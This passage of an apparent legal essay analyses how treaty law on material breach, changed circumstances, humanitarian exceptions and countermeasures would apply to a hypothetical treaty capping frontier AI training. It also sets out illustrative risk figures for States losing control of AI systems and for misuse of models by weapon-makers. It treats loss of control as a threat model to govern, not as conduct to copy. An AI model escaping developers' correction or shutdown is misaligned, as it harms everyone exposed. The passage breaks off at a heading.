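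Now suppose the parties fear losing control of AI, meaning that someone builds a system its developers can no longer correct or shut down. Each State that trains beyond the cap has a 4 per cent chance of losing control, independently of the others, and the damage reaches everybody. While all three observe the cap, the chance is zero. B's run raises it to 4 per cent. If A follows, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent. If C follows too, it is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 per cent.

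| Danger to A | All observe the cap | Only B exceeds it | A follows B | C follows too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival coerces or defeats A | 1% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Someone loses control of an AI system | 0% | 4% | 7.8% | 11.5% |

In the second row, suspension almost doubles the danger to A instead of restoring its position, because A's citizens bear the risk from A's own model as well as from B's. The second premise fails too. A and C have lost part of what they gained from the cap because of B's run, but by staying within the cap they still keep the risk at 4 per cent instead of 11.5.

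A could answer that it would develop AI more carefully than B, and could use its model to protect itself and others from B's model. But even if A's care cut its own chance of disaster to 1 per cent, the total would still rise from 4 to about 5 per cent. A's model would then have to lower B's chance by about a quarter to bring the total back to 4 per cent. That is possible, for example if A's model found flaws in B's safeguards and B's engineers fixed them. But it is hard to work carefully in a race, and B might cut corners when it saw A catching up.

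A better reply is that the accidents may not be independent. Perhaps systems of this size are either all controllable or all uncontrollable, for reasons that nobody yet understands. The chance of disaster would then stay at 4 per cent however many States trained them, so A would not increase it by following B. A's suspension would still not restore the earlier position of zero risk, but the military argument could be decisive.

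Governments will probably fear both giving way to a rival and losing control of AI. In the table, following B lowers A's military risk by 5 points and raises the risk of losing control by a little under 4. A does better to keep the cap if it considers losing control more than about 1.3 times as bad as giving way to B. If A expects C to follow too, the risk of losing control rises by 7.5 points, and A should keep the cap even if it considers losing control only about two-thirds as bad. These thresholds are sensitive to the estimated chance of losing control. If that chance is 0.1 per cent for each developer instead of 4, following B alone adds only 0.1 points, and A would have to consider losing control some fifty times as bad to keep the cap. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to cause human extinction may well accept that ratio, but a defence ministry may not.

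A complete pause on frontier training differs in one respect, because its purpose is often to gain time. Suppose that A, B and C stop for five years so that researchers can learn to control more powerful systems, but B secretly resumes and will have such a system in one year. The second premise now holds even for people who fear only loss of control, because A's continued pause can no longer give the researchers five years. But the third premise still fails, because A would not recover the four lost years by resuming too, and the dangerous system may arrive sooner with two developers.

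The third premise is not strictly part of the legal test. Article 60(2)(c) requires only that a breach radically change every party's position "with respect to the further performance of its obligations". If the parties fear one another, B's breach clearly does this, because the cap used to keep A level with B and now keeps A behind. If they fear only loss of control, the breach changes almost nothing about A's performance, since A's restraint prevented 4 points of risk before B's run and still prevents 3.8. In that case the cap looks more like an integral duty, and C could argue that A has no right to suspend it. The International Law Commission gives C some support, because it justified the rule as a way for parties to protect themselves against a violator's arms, and A does not protect itself from an uncontrollable model by building another.

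A tribunal would probably still side with A. Disarmament was the Commission's own example, and A need only show that the cap was partly about military balance. C's argument would be much stronger if the parties had written in the preamble that they were limiting training because nobody could yet control larger models. A right to suspend the cap does not oblige A to exceed it. The right may be worth having as a deterrent, though B may doubt that A would carry out a threat that endangers A too.

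### A rival State that never signed

Suppose instead that A, B and C all comply, but a fourth State, D, which never joined the treaty, trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. This is as dangerous for A as the same run by B. But Article 60 applies only to a breach by a party, and a treaty does not bind a State that has not consented to it, so D's run gives A no right to suspend the cap or take countermeasures.

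A can still refuse to sell D chips, because clause 7 covers only the parties. That refusal is retorsion unless some other agreement forbids it. A, B and C can also agree at any time to raise the cap or end the treaty, but the case is hard if C refuses.

A would then have to rely on Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke believes the article would likely be satisfied if, for example, a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. But he does not go through the article's conditions one by one, and they are hard to meet.

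A fundamental change of circumstances can release a party from a treaty only if the parties did not foresee it and the circumstances that changed existed when they concluded the treaty. Those circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. The International Law Commission worded the article negatively, so that a party may not invoke a change "unless" it meets these conditions, to emphasize that the ground was exceptional. It noted that domestic courts had often accepted the principle but had always refused to apply it to the case before them.

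A may find the essential-basis requirement the easiest to meet. It could argue that all three governments accepted the cap because they were the only States able to train such models. It would need evidence of the others' reasons as well as its own, because the text refers to the consent of "the parties". In 1932 France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that changed circumstances had ended old arrangements for customs-free zones near Geneva. The Court accepted Switzerland's reply that the parties had not made the treaty on the basis of those circumstances, and that France had waited unreasonably long to raise the point. A should therefore protest as soon as D starts to build.

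It is much harder to argue that nobody foresaw D's progress. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China sign, while some States outside the agreement have "much less but non-negligible capability" to develop frontier AI. Governments that knew this when they signed could hardly claim that D's progress was unforeseen, though they might say that it came far sooner than anyone expected. Similarly, in the Danube case, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument from changed circumstances partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen.

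Even an unforeseen change releases a party only if it transforms the obligations themselves. In 1973 the same Court rejected Iceland's claim that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement with Britain to take disputes to the Court. It held that a change must increase the burden of the obligation until performance becomes something essentially different from what the party undertook. D's run does not change A's duty under clause 1, which is to stay below 10^26 operations. A would have to argue that staying level with its rivals and staying behind one of them are essentially different undertakings. That argument is respectable if the parties feared one another, but weak if they feared loss of control, because A's restraint still reduces that danger by nearly as much as it did before D's run. Finke assumes that the main risks from AI threaten all of humanity, which counts against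 his suggestion, although he also wants the signatories to be able to stay ahead of a State outside the treaty.

Past practice offers little encouragement to A. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and both tested nuclear weapons after it entered into force. The only party to withdraw was North Korea, which blamed American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The parallel is imperfect because neither India nor Pakistan overtook the largest nuclear powers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer parallel. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. When the United States withdrew in 2002, President George W. Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by non-parties, namely terrorists and "rogue" States. But he used the treaty's withdrawal clause, not the law on changed circumstances.

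Article 62 also bars a party from relying on a change that results from its own breach. If A's largest company had moved its training to D to escape the cap, and A had allowed the runs in violation of clause 1, A could not rely on D's sudden progress.

Under Article 62, A would also probably have to give up the whole treaty, including the hotline, whereas Article 60 would let it suspend only the cap. Article 44 lets a State invoke Article 62 against a single clause only if that clause was not an essential basis of the others' consent, and the cap surely was. In a 1920s dispute between Bremen and Prussia, which the International Law Commission mentions, a German court similarly refused to apply the principle behind Article 62 where one side wanted release only from restrictive clauses that had formed an essential part of the bargain.

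The Commission expected the rule to serve mainly as a way to press for renegotiation, and to matter seldom or never in treaties with a fixed term or a right to leave on notice. The agreement Finke recommends would have both, with an initial term of five years and withdrawal for extraordinary events on four months' notice. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no State outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The Washington Naval Treaty had a limited term but still contained its own provision on changed circumstances. The example treaty could likewise specify what happens if a State outside it exceeds the cap. If its negotiators fear loss of control as much as they fear D, they would do better to provide for an urgent meeting on a new limit than to let the cap lapse automatically.

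## Duties to protect people, which a breach does not release

If B's secret run lets A suspend the training cap, A's AI companies will probably ask what else A can suspend. Clause 4, on safeguards for models that could help someone make mass-casualty weapons, is an obvious candidate, because testing those safeguards costs money and delays sales. But Article 60 has an exception for provisions that protect people, and the rules on countermeasures have similar exceptions.

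### The exception that Switzerland proposed

The International Law Commission's 1966 draft had no such exception. Switzerland proposed one on 9 May 1969, less than two weeks before the Vienna Conference ended. The Swiss government is the custodian of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians in wartime. Under the draft, a government whose enemy murdered prisoners could have called this a material breach and suspended its own duty to feed and shelter the prisoners it held. According to *Vienna Convention of 1969 on the Law of Treaties and Humanitarian Law* (Daniel, 1972), a common view during the Second World War was already that the main humanitarian conventions belonged to general international law, and were even peremptory norms, which States cannot set aside by treaty. The Conference added the exception by 88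 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

Article 60(5) exempts provisions "relating to the protection of the human person" in "treaties of a humanitarian character" from the rules on material breach. The first phrase describes a clause and the second describes the whole treaty, so a clause has to meet both conditions. The protections in the Geneva Conventions easily do. A trade agreement might forbid forced labour in export factories, which certainly protects people, but few lawyers would call the agreement humanitarian. On a literal reading, a party could suspend that clause after another party's material breach.

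The paragraph ends with an example, "in particular" provisions that prohibit reprisals against the people whom such treaties protect. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a State at war commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Because the ban on reprisals is only an example, a protective clause can qualify even if the treaty doesn't mention them.

The United Nations' *Proposals and Amendments submitted to the Plenary Conference* contains the original Swiss text, which differs from the final version in two important ways. Switzerland wrote of reprisals against "protected persons", a technical term in the Geneva Conventions, while the final version covers anyone whom a humanitarian treaty protects. Switzerland also wanted to disapply all "the foregoing paragraphs" of Article 60, but the final version disapplies only paragraphs 1 to 3. It leaves paragraph 4, which gives priority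 to the treaty's own provisions on breach. States can therefore still write a right of release into a humanitarian treaty, but they do not get one by default.

Article 60(5) does not prevent a State from withdrawing from a treaty. The Geneva Conventions let any party leave on a year's notice, but a State at war remains bound until there is peace and the people they protect have returned home.

### Closing the other routes

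Article 50 of the 2001 Articles prevents a government that cannot suspend its duty to prisoners from justifying their mistreatment as a countermeasure. Under Article 50(1)(c), countermeasures may not affect "obligations of a humanitarian character prohibiting reprisals", a provision the International Law Commission modelled on Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention. Article 50(1)(b) also protects obligations "for the protection of fundamental human rights", whatever kind of treaty contains them.

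The word "fundamental" keeps this from covering every right in every treaty. In *Countermeasures*, the Commission points to rights, such as the right not to be tortured, that the main human rights treaties do not let governments suspend even in war or a public emergency. It also cites a UN committee's 1997 comment on economic sanctions, which distinguished putting pressure on a country's rulers from inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people. An otherwise lawful embargo against B can therefore break the law if it deprives B's hospitals of medicine.

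Even after a treaty has ended, Article 43 of the Vienna Convention requires a State to perform any obligation in the treaty that it would have under international law anyway. A State that left the Genocide Convention, for example, would still have a duty under customary law not to commit genocide. Article 43 creates no duties of its own, so its value depends on what the rest of international law already requires.

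### Why the breach gives no ground for release

One can put the reasoning behind these rules as an argument:

1. A State owes some duties to people who did not commit the breach, or performs them for those people's sake.
2. Another State's breach does not weaken these people's claim to protection.
3. A breach can release a State only from duties to those whose claim it has weakened.
4. So the breach does not release the State from these duties.

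The second premise holds only when people's claim to protection does not come from the bargain between the States. Their innocence is not enough. Suppose a man insures his life for his daughter's benefit and then stops paying the premiums. When he dies, the insurer owes her nothing, although she has broken no promise. Her claim came from a contract between her father and the insurer, so his default could end it.

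A prisoner's claim not to be tortured seems to be of this independent kind. Craven (2000), in *Legal Differentiation and the Concept of the Human Rights Treaty*, notes that human rights treaties typically "recognise" rights, which implies that the rights already existed. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives them from human dignity. But he adds that the treaty form supports the opposite view, because if a human rights treaty is a contract between governments, the people it protects just happen to benefit from it, as the daughter did from her father's contract. Craven thinks this view is tenable, but that its theoretical and practical drawbacks may well outweigh any harm in treating human rights treaties as special.

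Lawyers have not agreed on the reason for Article 60(5) either. Craven mentions three: that individuals would be the innocent victims, which Waldock suggested in 1966; that the interests of the international community are involved; and that other States have no specific legal interest in the breach. The last reason would fit clause 4 poorly, because A has a direct interest in whether B's models help people make weapons that could be used against A. But that reason cannot fully explain Article 60(5), because a government also has a direct interest in how the enemy treats its captured soldiers, and the paragraph was written mainly for cases like theirs. The innocent-victim reason explains why prisoners are protected and would also support clause 4.

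It can be hard to tell whether a State owes a duty to people themselves or only to their government. In 2007 and 2008, two tribunals considered a Mexican tax on soft drinks, which Mexico defended as a countermeasure against the United States. American companies claimed that the tax violated their investor protections under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The Corn Products International tribunal held that investors had rights of their own under the agreement, which a countermeasure against their government could not take away. In a parallel case brought by Archer Daniels Midland, the tribunal thought that the States owed the protections only to one another, but it still rejected Mexico's defence because the tax was not meant to bring the United States into compliance. The Corn Products tribunal added that a countermeasure may harm outsiders' interests as long as it does not infringe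 their rights. By that reasoning, a chip buyer in B that went bankrupt because A suspended clause 7 could not complain, since only the three States have rights under the clause.

### Prisoners, civilians and soldiers under gas

In October 1942 Germany chained more than a thousand Allied prisoners, most of them captured in the raid on Dieppe, after finding British orders to tie captives' hands. Britain and Canada responded by chaining German prisoners, although the 1929 Geneva Convention bound all three countries and prohibited reprisals against prisoners of war. Britain and Canada stopped in December, but Germany continued for most of the following year. The British and Canadian reprisal put more men in chains and did not get the Allied prisoners unchained, though a single episode cannot prove that reprisals never work.

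In a milder case, Ethiopia suspended prisoner exchanges after its war with Eritrea while it sought news of missing soldiers whom it believed Eritrea had captured. Eritrea argued before a claims commission that this could not be a lawful countermeasure, because countermeasures may not affect humanitarian obligations. In 2003 the commission called Eritrea's arguments "well founded in law", but did not find them enough to show that Ethiopia had violated its duty to send prisoners home. It accepted that Eritrea's behaviour did not cancel the prisoners' rights, but it considered both sides' conduct in judging whether Ethiopia had delayed too long. So reciprocity can affect how quickly a State must perform a humanitarian duty, even where it cannot release the State from that duty.

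The leading case on civilians is *Kupreškić*, which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in January 2000. In April 1993 Bosnian Croat soldiers had killed more than a hundred Muslim inhabitants of the village of Ahmići. Some of the defendants pointed to Muslim attacks on Croats, and the judges replied that the other side's crimes were no defence. They went on to say that the law prohibits all reprisals against civilians, describing such killings as the deaths of people "more or less chosen at random", with no requirement of guilt and no trial. In their view, reprisals against civilians and fundamental human rights were "absolutely inconsistent legal concepts". (The appeal judges later acquitted three of the defendants, because of weak evidence.)

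The moral reasoning is hard to fault, but the judges had less support for their view that this was already customary law everywhere. They relied on what the International Law Commission's 1996 draft said about reprisals in civil wars, and extended it to wars between States because it would be "absurd" to allow there what the law forbids in a civil war. That is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that States have already done so.

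Some States have deliberately kept a right of reprisal. Additional Protocol I of 1977 prohibits reprisals against civilians, including those on the enemy's side of the front. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it stated that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, it would consider itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol otherwise prohibits. It would do so only to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Britain's military manual of 2004 rejected the reasoning in *Kupreškić*. The United States has not ratified the Protocol. The ban on reprisals is well established for prisoners and other people in a State's hands, but whether it also protects civilians in enemy territory is still open to argument, at least for States that never accepted it.

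Human rights treaties are also hard, in practice, to suspend against a single State. France could stop buying Belgian goods, but it could hardly suspend the ban on torture towards Belgium alone. Craven argues that two States that agreed to suspend a human rights treaty between themselves would achieve almost nothing, because each would still owe the same standards of treatment to every other party. The Commission called reciprocal countermeasures in this field "inconceivable", because States owe these obligations to individuals as well as to one another.

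Poison gas is the hardest case for the argument, because the law has treated it in two opposite ways. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned gas and bacteriological weapons in war. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined on condition that the Protocol would stop binding them towards any enemy that used the banned weapons, or whose allies did. In effect, they promised only not to use them first. When the United States joined in 1975, it reserved the right to retaliate with gas but not with bacteriological weapons.

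Soldiers in the opposing trenches had not decided to use gas, so on the argument above their government's breach should not have exposed them to it. One reply is that an army may lawfully kill enemy soldiers by other means, but may never kill prisoners. Another is that an army that alone gives up gas is at a disadvantage, so the promise works like the limits on warships described earlier. Neither reply does much to justify exposing civilians downwind. Most of the reservations predate Article 60(5), but they would not contradict it even if they were newer. Article 60(5) removes the general right to respond to a breach, and these States relied on a special right that they had written into their reservations.

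Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and they may not make reservations to its articles. *Countermeasures* explains that if a treaty forbids suspending an obligation under any circumstances, a State cannot suspend it as a countermeasure. A party therefore may not reply with gas to an enemy's gas attack.

States could risk making that promise partly because the Convention also required them to destroy their stocks under inspection and provided for help to any party attacked with gas. The strongest military powers also had other weapons to deter an attack. Even so, a party may withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, and an enemy's gas attack might well be such an event. Under the Convention, as under Article 43, withdrawal leaves a State's duties under other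 rules intact.

### Safeguards against misuse

Clause 4 passes the first test in Article 60(5), because its whole purpose is to protect people from mass-casualty weapons. The second test, that the treaty be "of a humanitarian character", is harder to meet. The treaty covers dangerous AI in general and includes inspections, arbitration and trade in chips, so A could argue that it is an arms control treaty. C could reply that even the chip clause is there to make the protective clauses acceptable, and that the innocent-victim reason applies to clause 4 as strongly as to any rule on prisoners. On the wording alone, A has a slightly better case.

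A would still find it hard to get out of clause 4 on its own. It cannot drop the safeguards towards B alone, because a weapon-maker who uses its model could strike anywhere, including in C. To suspend the clause towards everyone, A would have to show that B's breach radically changed its position, but B's secret run has not affected A's reasons for keeping weapon-makers away from its models. Article 60(5) matters most if C also wants to suspend clause 4, because A and C could otherwise agree to do so without B. The exception is then the main rule in Article 60 that would stop them from giving up protection meant for other people.

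Calling the waiver a countermeasure would not justify it either, because Article 50(1)(b) protects fundamental rights, including the right to life, from countermeasures. A government that let its companies sell a model able to help poisoners might well violate its duty to protect the lives of its own population. Whether it owes the same duty to people in other countries is disputed.

Some of clause 4 would survive even if the treaty ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to help anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires all States to refrain from supporting non-State groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government would probably break these rules if it knew that a model in its territory was helping a group to make nerve gas and did nothing. But neither rule requires anyone to test a model before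 selling it, so Article 43 preserves the core of clause 4 but not the testing requirement, which is its most useful part.

The case is harder if B breaks clause 4 itself. A might say that its own safeguards are pointless once B's model is available without any. To see when this is true, suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people worldwide would try to make a mass-casualty weapon if a model helped them, and that each would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. Suppose also that A's model is as good as B's.

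If B's companies sell their model only inside B, it might reach 100 of these people, and the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 1 per cent. If A then sells its model without safeguards and reaches the other 900, the chance rises to about 9.5 per cent. B's carelessness therefore does little to reduce the value of A's safeguards.

If B's companies have instead published the weights of their model, all 1,000 people can already use it, and the chance is 9.5 per cent whether or not A sells an equally good model. A does not need a right of release to sell one. Clause 4 covers models that could "seriously help" a weapon-maker, and A could reasonably argue that a model no better than one already on the internet gives no serious help. But if A's next model doubled each person's chance of success, selling it without safeguards would raise the yearly risk to about 18 per cent,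 and clause 4 would apply in full.

### Which AI duties should survive a breach

The reasoning about clause 4 could easily be taken too far, because every AI safety rule protects people in some way. The training cap may protect them from an AI that nobody can control, the ban on publishing weights from criminals, and inspections from undetected cheating. If all these clauses counted as "relating to the protection of the human person" in a humanitarian treaty, A could not suspend any of them, however serious B's breach. B could then cheat on the cap knowing that A and C had to keep to it, and a cautious government would refuse to sign.

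There is also a legal reason not to read Article 60(5) as covering every rule that makes people safer. Disarmament treaties protect people too, and the Commission wrote the rule now in Article 60(2)(c) largely for them. Under the broader reading, parties would lose the right to suspend the treaties that rule was mainly meant for.

A narrower test could be whether suspending a duty would itself endanger people who took no part in the breach. As it stands, this test is still too broad, because it would cover a State that builds missiles in response to its rival's missiles and so endangers the rival's population. Those missiles will not hurt anyone unless the State later decides to fire them, and other rules govern that decision. When a company releases a model without safeguards, by contrast, whoever uses the model makes the next decision.

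So a better test is whether people who took no part in the breach would be in serious danger if A did what the clause forbids, without any further decision by A. Neither Article 60 nor the 2001 Articles contains this test, which is proposed here for deciding which clauses of an AI treaty deserve the protection that Article 60(5) gives to the rules on prisoners.

| What A wants to do | Who would be in danger without a further decision by A | Should the duty survive? |
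|---|---|---|
| Stop selling chips to B (clause 7) | Normally nobody | No |
| Exceed the training cap to keep level with B's military (clause 1) | Nobody, if A can control the model | No |
| Exceed the cap although A may be unable to control the result (clause 1) | Potentially everybody | Yes |
| Deploy a dangerous model without safeguards (clause 4) | Anyone whom its users might attack | Yes |
| Publish the weights of a top model (clause 5) | Anyone whom its users might attack | Yes |

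The test gives sensible results for the older cases. A State that starves its prisoners harms them directly, so its duty to feed them survives. On gas, the test gives the same result as the Convention of 1993, not the reservations of the 1920s, because soldiers are in danger as soon as the enemy breaks the rule. Someone who thinks those reservations were justified will want a weaker test, perhaps one that protects only people whom an army could not lawfully attack in any case. That version would still protect the public from misuse of AI.

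A can usually suspend the chip clause without endangering people, but not always. If A's embargo left hospitals in B without the computers that run their scanners, it would endanger patients without any further decision by A. The UN committee's distinction between rulers and vulnerable people would favour an exception for medical equipment, while A could still refuse chips for B's large training centres.

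The two rows for clause 1 show the test's main weakness. The result depends on whether the larger model would be controllable, which governments and experts disagree about. At the 4 per cent chance of losing control used earlier, the danger to outsiders is serious and the cap should survive. At 0.1 per cent, governments would disagree about whether the danger is serious, because the word has no agreed threshold here. A would also be judging its own case, since it wants to train the model.

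Negotiators should settle this themselves rather than leave it to a tribunal. They could borrow the words of the Chemical Weapons Convention and provide that no party will break clause 4 or clause 5 "under any circumstances", including after another party's breach. The treaty's own rule would then apply, so the parties would not need to argue about whether the treaty is humanitarian. Negotiators should use the same words in clause 1 if they mainly fear losing control, but leave A its right to suspend if they mainly fear one another.

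### Whether unconditional duties reward a careless rival

One objection is that this is unfair to the careful party. If A must keep its safeguards whatever B does, B can drop its own, sell its models sooner and take A's customers without fearing that A will do the same. The threat of retaliation in kind may have helped to keep gas off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, when both sides had large stocks. Britain used similar reasoning in its statement on Additional Protocol I, which keeps the threat of reprisals in order to protect British civilians.

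But a threat to drop safeguards is a poor deterrent. Gas fired at an enemy's trenches mostly harms the enemy, whereas a model that helps weapon-makers is at least as likely to harm the country that released it. B would have good reason to doubt that A would carry out the threat, and if A did, its own people would suffer for B's breach. The threat might be more credible if A could release an unsafeguarded model only inside B, but that would be a reprisal against B's civilians, and the case against it is the same as in *Kupreškić*.

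A can also respond to B's breach in other ways. A State taking countermeasures may suspend an obligation unrelated to the one breached, although the Commission thought that suspending a related one was more likely to be proportionate. If B released unsafeguarded models, A could therefore withhold chips it had agreed to supply, provided it met the other conditions for countermeasures. A could also use retorsion. Neither response would expose anyone to a weapon, and chips are probably worth more to B than A's promise on safeguards.

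The reward for carelessness may also be smaller than it looks, because clause 4 restricts deployment but not research. A's developers can work on their next model while they test the current one's safeguards. If testing took two months and A had the seven-month lead that Finke estimates for American models, the delay would use up less than a third of A's lead in products and need not affect its lead in research. The argument is weaker if sales pay for research, as they do at the large AI companies, or if testing takes much longer than two months. A clause so broad that it kept most useful models off the market would be very expensive for one party to follow alone.

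A can correct a mistaken chip embargo by selling the chips later and paying compensation. But if it drops its safeguards because it wrongly believes B has dropped its own, it cannot take back what a weapon-maker learns from its model in the meantime. A conditional clause 4 would make the public's safety depend on each government's intelligence about the other's companies and on each government's honesty, which Waldock had good reason to doubt.

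The remaining objection is that some governments may accept a duty on safeguards only if they can drop it when a rival does, just as many States accepted the Gas Protocol only with a right to retaliate. A conditional promise by all the leading AI powers might protect more people than an unconditional one by half of them. If negotiators face that choice, a withdrawal clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better compromise than automatic release. A withdrawing government would have to give 90 days' notice and state its reasons, so the other parties would have time to dispute them and to prepare for the models it might then release.

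## Countermeasures must be temporary, reversible and proportionate

If A responds to B's secret run by refusing to sell it chips, A can try to justify the embargo either as a suspension of clause 7 under Article 60 or as a countermeasure. A countermeasure would suit A better if it still wants to keep the treaty working and bring B back under the cap.

After Hungary abandoned its part of the Danube dams, Czechoslovakia could have invoked that conduct as a ground for ending the 1977 treaty, but this "would not have brought the Project any nearer to completion", according to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Czechoslovakia instead insisted that Hungary perform the treaty, and acted alone on the river only when Hungary kept refusing.

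### An excuse instead of a release

A countermeasure, unlike suspension, would leave clause 7 in force. Article 22 of the 2001 Articles excuses A's failure to deliver chips only "if and to the extent" that it is a proper countermeasure. Once B corrects its violation, A loses that excuse and breaches clause 7 the next time it refuses a sale. Neither side has to revive the clause or agree on anything first.

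A State that loses an argument under the law of treaties can also still plead countermeasures, because the law of treaties determines whether a treaty is in force, while the law of State responsibility determines what follows when a State fails to perform it. Slovakia, which took over the dispute from Czechoslovakia, argued mainly that diverting the Danube was close to what Hungary had agreed to in 1977. Its fallback was that the diversion "could be presented as a justified countermeasure". The judges rejected the main argument and then examined whether the diversion met the conditions for a countermeasure.

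### What A may withhold, and for how long

The word "only" in Article 49(1) restricts both the target and the purpose of countermeasures. A may act against B only if B has in fact committed a violation, and only to induce B to stop it and make reparation. A practical test of purpose is whether B could end the measure by complying. An embargo that A declares permanent, or fixes at five years whatever B does, fails this test and is a punishment.

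Article 49(2) limits A to withholding performance "for the time being", and only of obligations that it owes to B. Under Article 53, A must stop as soon as B has complied. B may well comply only in part, for example by admitting inspectors but refusing to pay for the harm it caused. In 2008, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body relied on Article 53 to support its view that countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer has complied fully. A could therefore keep its embargo after partial compliance, though a severe embargo would be harder to justify as the remaining injury shrank.

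Article 49(3) requires a State taking countermeasures to choose measures that let it resume performing its obligations later, "as far as possible". In *Countermeasures*, the Commission accepts that some effects cannot be reversed. For instance, if a State withholds advance notice of an activity, giving notice after the activity has taken place is useless. But a State that inflicts irreparable damage is probably punishing the other State, and a State that can choose between several lawful and effective measures should take one that it can reverse.

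The Commission gave several reasons for not limiting the injured State to responses in kind. That State may have no matching obligation, or may already have performed it, and considerations of humanity rule out many responses in kind. In an earlier draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) also said that a rule allowing only matching responses would "place a premium on outrages" to which the injured State was not prepared to descend. The final version omits this sentence, but the point applies well to AI. If B published the weights of a dangerous model and A could respond only in kind, A would have to publish its own model's weights or do nothing.

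A matching response is still safer for A, because a tribunal can compare the two sides' losses directly when both withhold the same thing.

### Harm to outsiders

Almost any measure strong enough to change a government's behaviour will also hurt people and States that did nothing wrong. Under the Corn Products ruling on Mexico's soft-drink tax, a countermeasure may damage the interests of these third parties but not take away their rights.

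The American company Corn Products International had invested in Mexico to make corn syrup for soft drinks. In December 2001 the Mexican Congress put a 20 per cent tax on drinks sweetened with anything except cane sugar. Bottlers went back to sugar, and the company closed one of its plants. Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure, because the United States was keeping out Mexican sugar and had blocked the procedure for settling the dispute between the two governments. It also argued that investors had no substantive rights of their own under the free trade agreement and could only enforce their government's rights.

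The *Decision on Responsibility* (2008) from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, rejected the second argument for practical reasons. An investor runs its own case, keeps any compensation, and may even argue for a reading of the treaty that its government opposes. The tribunal found it hard to see how such an investor could be asserting someone else's rights.

A chip embargo would harm the interests of B's companies, not their rights. But if A instead confiscated a data centre in A owned by a company from B, and an investment treaty between A and B gave companies rights of their own, the company could sue A and win, even if B's breach excused A from liability to B.

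A must also respect the rights of states other than B. Even if C might resell A's chips to B, A has no excuse for breaking clause 7 by cutting off C's supply, because C has kept its promises. A could ask C to join the embargo or, if the treaty allows such conditions, require C to promise not to resell the chips as a condition of sale.

A countermeasure can also excuse A's breach of one treaty but leave A responsible under another. The Mexican tax violated world trade rules whether or not it was excused under the free trade agreement. If A and B both belong to the World Trade Organization, A's embargo will probably also need either the organisation's authorisation or a justification under the exception for essential security interests.

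### How much is too much

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", considering the gravity of the violation and "the rights in question". Three disputes show how tribunals developed this test and how roughly they apply it.

In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, Portuguese soldiers killed three Germans after a misunderstanding at Naulilaa, a frontier post in Angola. Troops from German South West Africa then attacked a series of Portuguese posts. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal held Germany responsible because Portugal had committed no violation, Germany had not first asked for redress, and the attacks were far too severe for the incident that provoked them. The arbitrators left open whether a reprisal had to be roughly equal to the offence, but they held that one "out of all proportion" to it was unlawful. Germany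 easily failed even this lenient standard. Today the attacks would also be unlawful as countermeasures because they involved force.

The second dispute arose in 1978, when Pan American wanted to fly passengers from the west coast of the United States to Paris, changing to a smaller aircraft in London. France refused to allow the change, and the United States responded by ordering a stop to Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles. *Countermeasures* describes those flights as suspended, but ICSID more accurately calls the order a threat, because the two governments agreed to arbitrate before it took effect.

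The arbitrators accepted the American response, even though closing a whole route looks harsher than forbidding a change of aircraft. They considered it not enough to compare the airlines' losses, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries and was defending a general policy as well as one service. Neither government had supplied enough evidence for an exact comparison, so the arbitrators settled for a "very approximative appreciation" and found that the response was not "clearly disproportionate". One of them, Paul Reuter, accepted this method but had serious doubts about the result. His doubts seem justified, because almost every government can say that a principle is at stake, and no tribunal can measure how important that principle is.

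The Danube case had the opposite outcome, although Czechoslovakia's grievance was much more serious than Pan American's. It had almost finished the works at Gabčíkovo, and leaving them idle would have meant considerable financial losses and possibly environmental damage. In October 1992 it dammed the river on its own territory and diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the water through its own canal and power station before returning it to the main bed.

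Hungary had agreed in 1977 to a diversion, but only as part of a joint project whose benefits the two countries would share. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary's refusal to continue was unlawful, but that Hungary still had its "basic right" to a fair share of the river. It therefore found Czechoslovakia's diversion disproportionate. The judges based this finding on the kind of right that Czechoslovakia had taken away, rather than weighing its financial losses against Hungary's loss of water. Having found the measure disproportionate, they did not need to decide whether it was reversible. The Court found both States in breach and called on them to carry out the treaty in light of events since 1989, according to its press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997).

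The Commission's wording became stricter over the same period. Its 1996 draft used a negative test, as the 1928 arbitrators had, requiring that a countermeasure "not be out of proportion" to the violation and its effects. The final Article 51 uses the positive word "commensurate", because the Commission feared that a negative test would give States too much latitude in a field where they are liable to abuse their powers. A government with no better evidence than the United States produced in 1978 might lose under the new wording.

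Tribunals may also ask whether a less severe measure would have been enough. In the Archer Daniels Midland case, the arbitrators found the Mexican tax disproportionate because Mexico could have put pressure on the United States in ways that did not harm the investors the agreement protected.

### The American measures under New START

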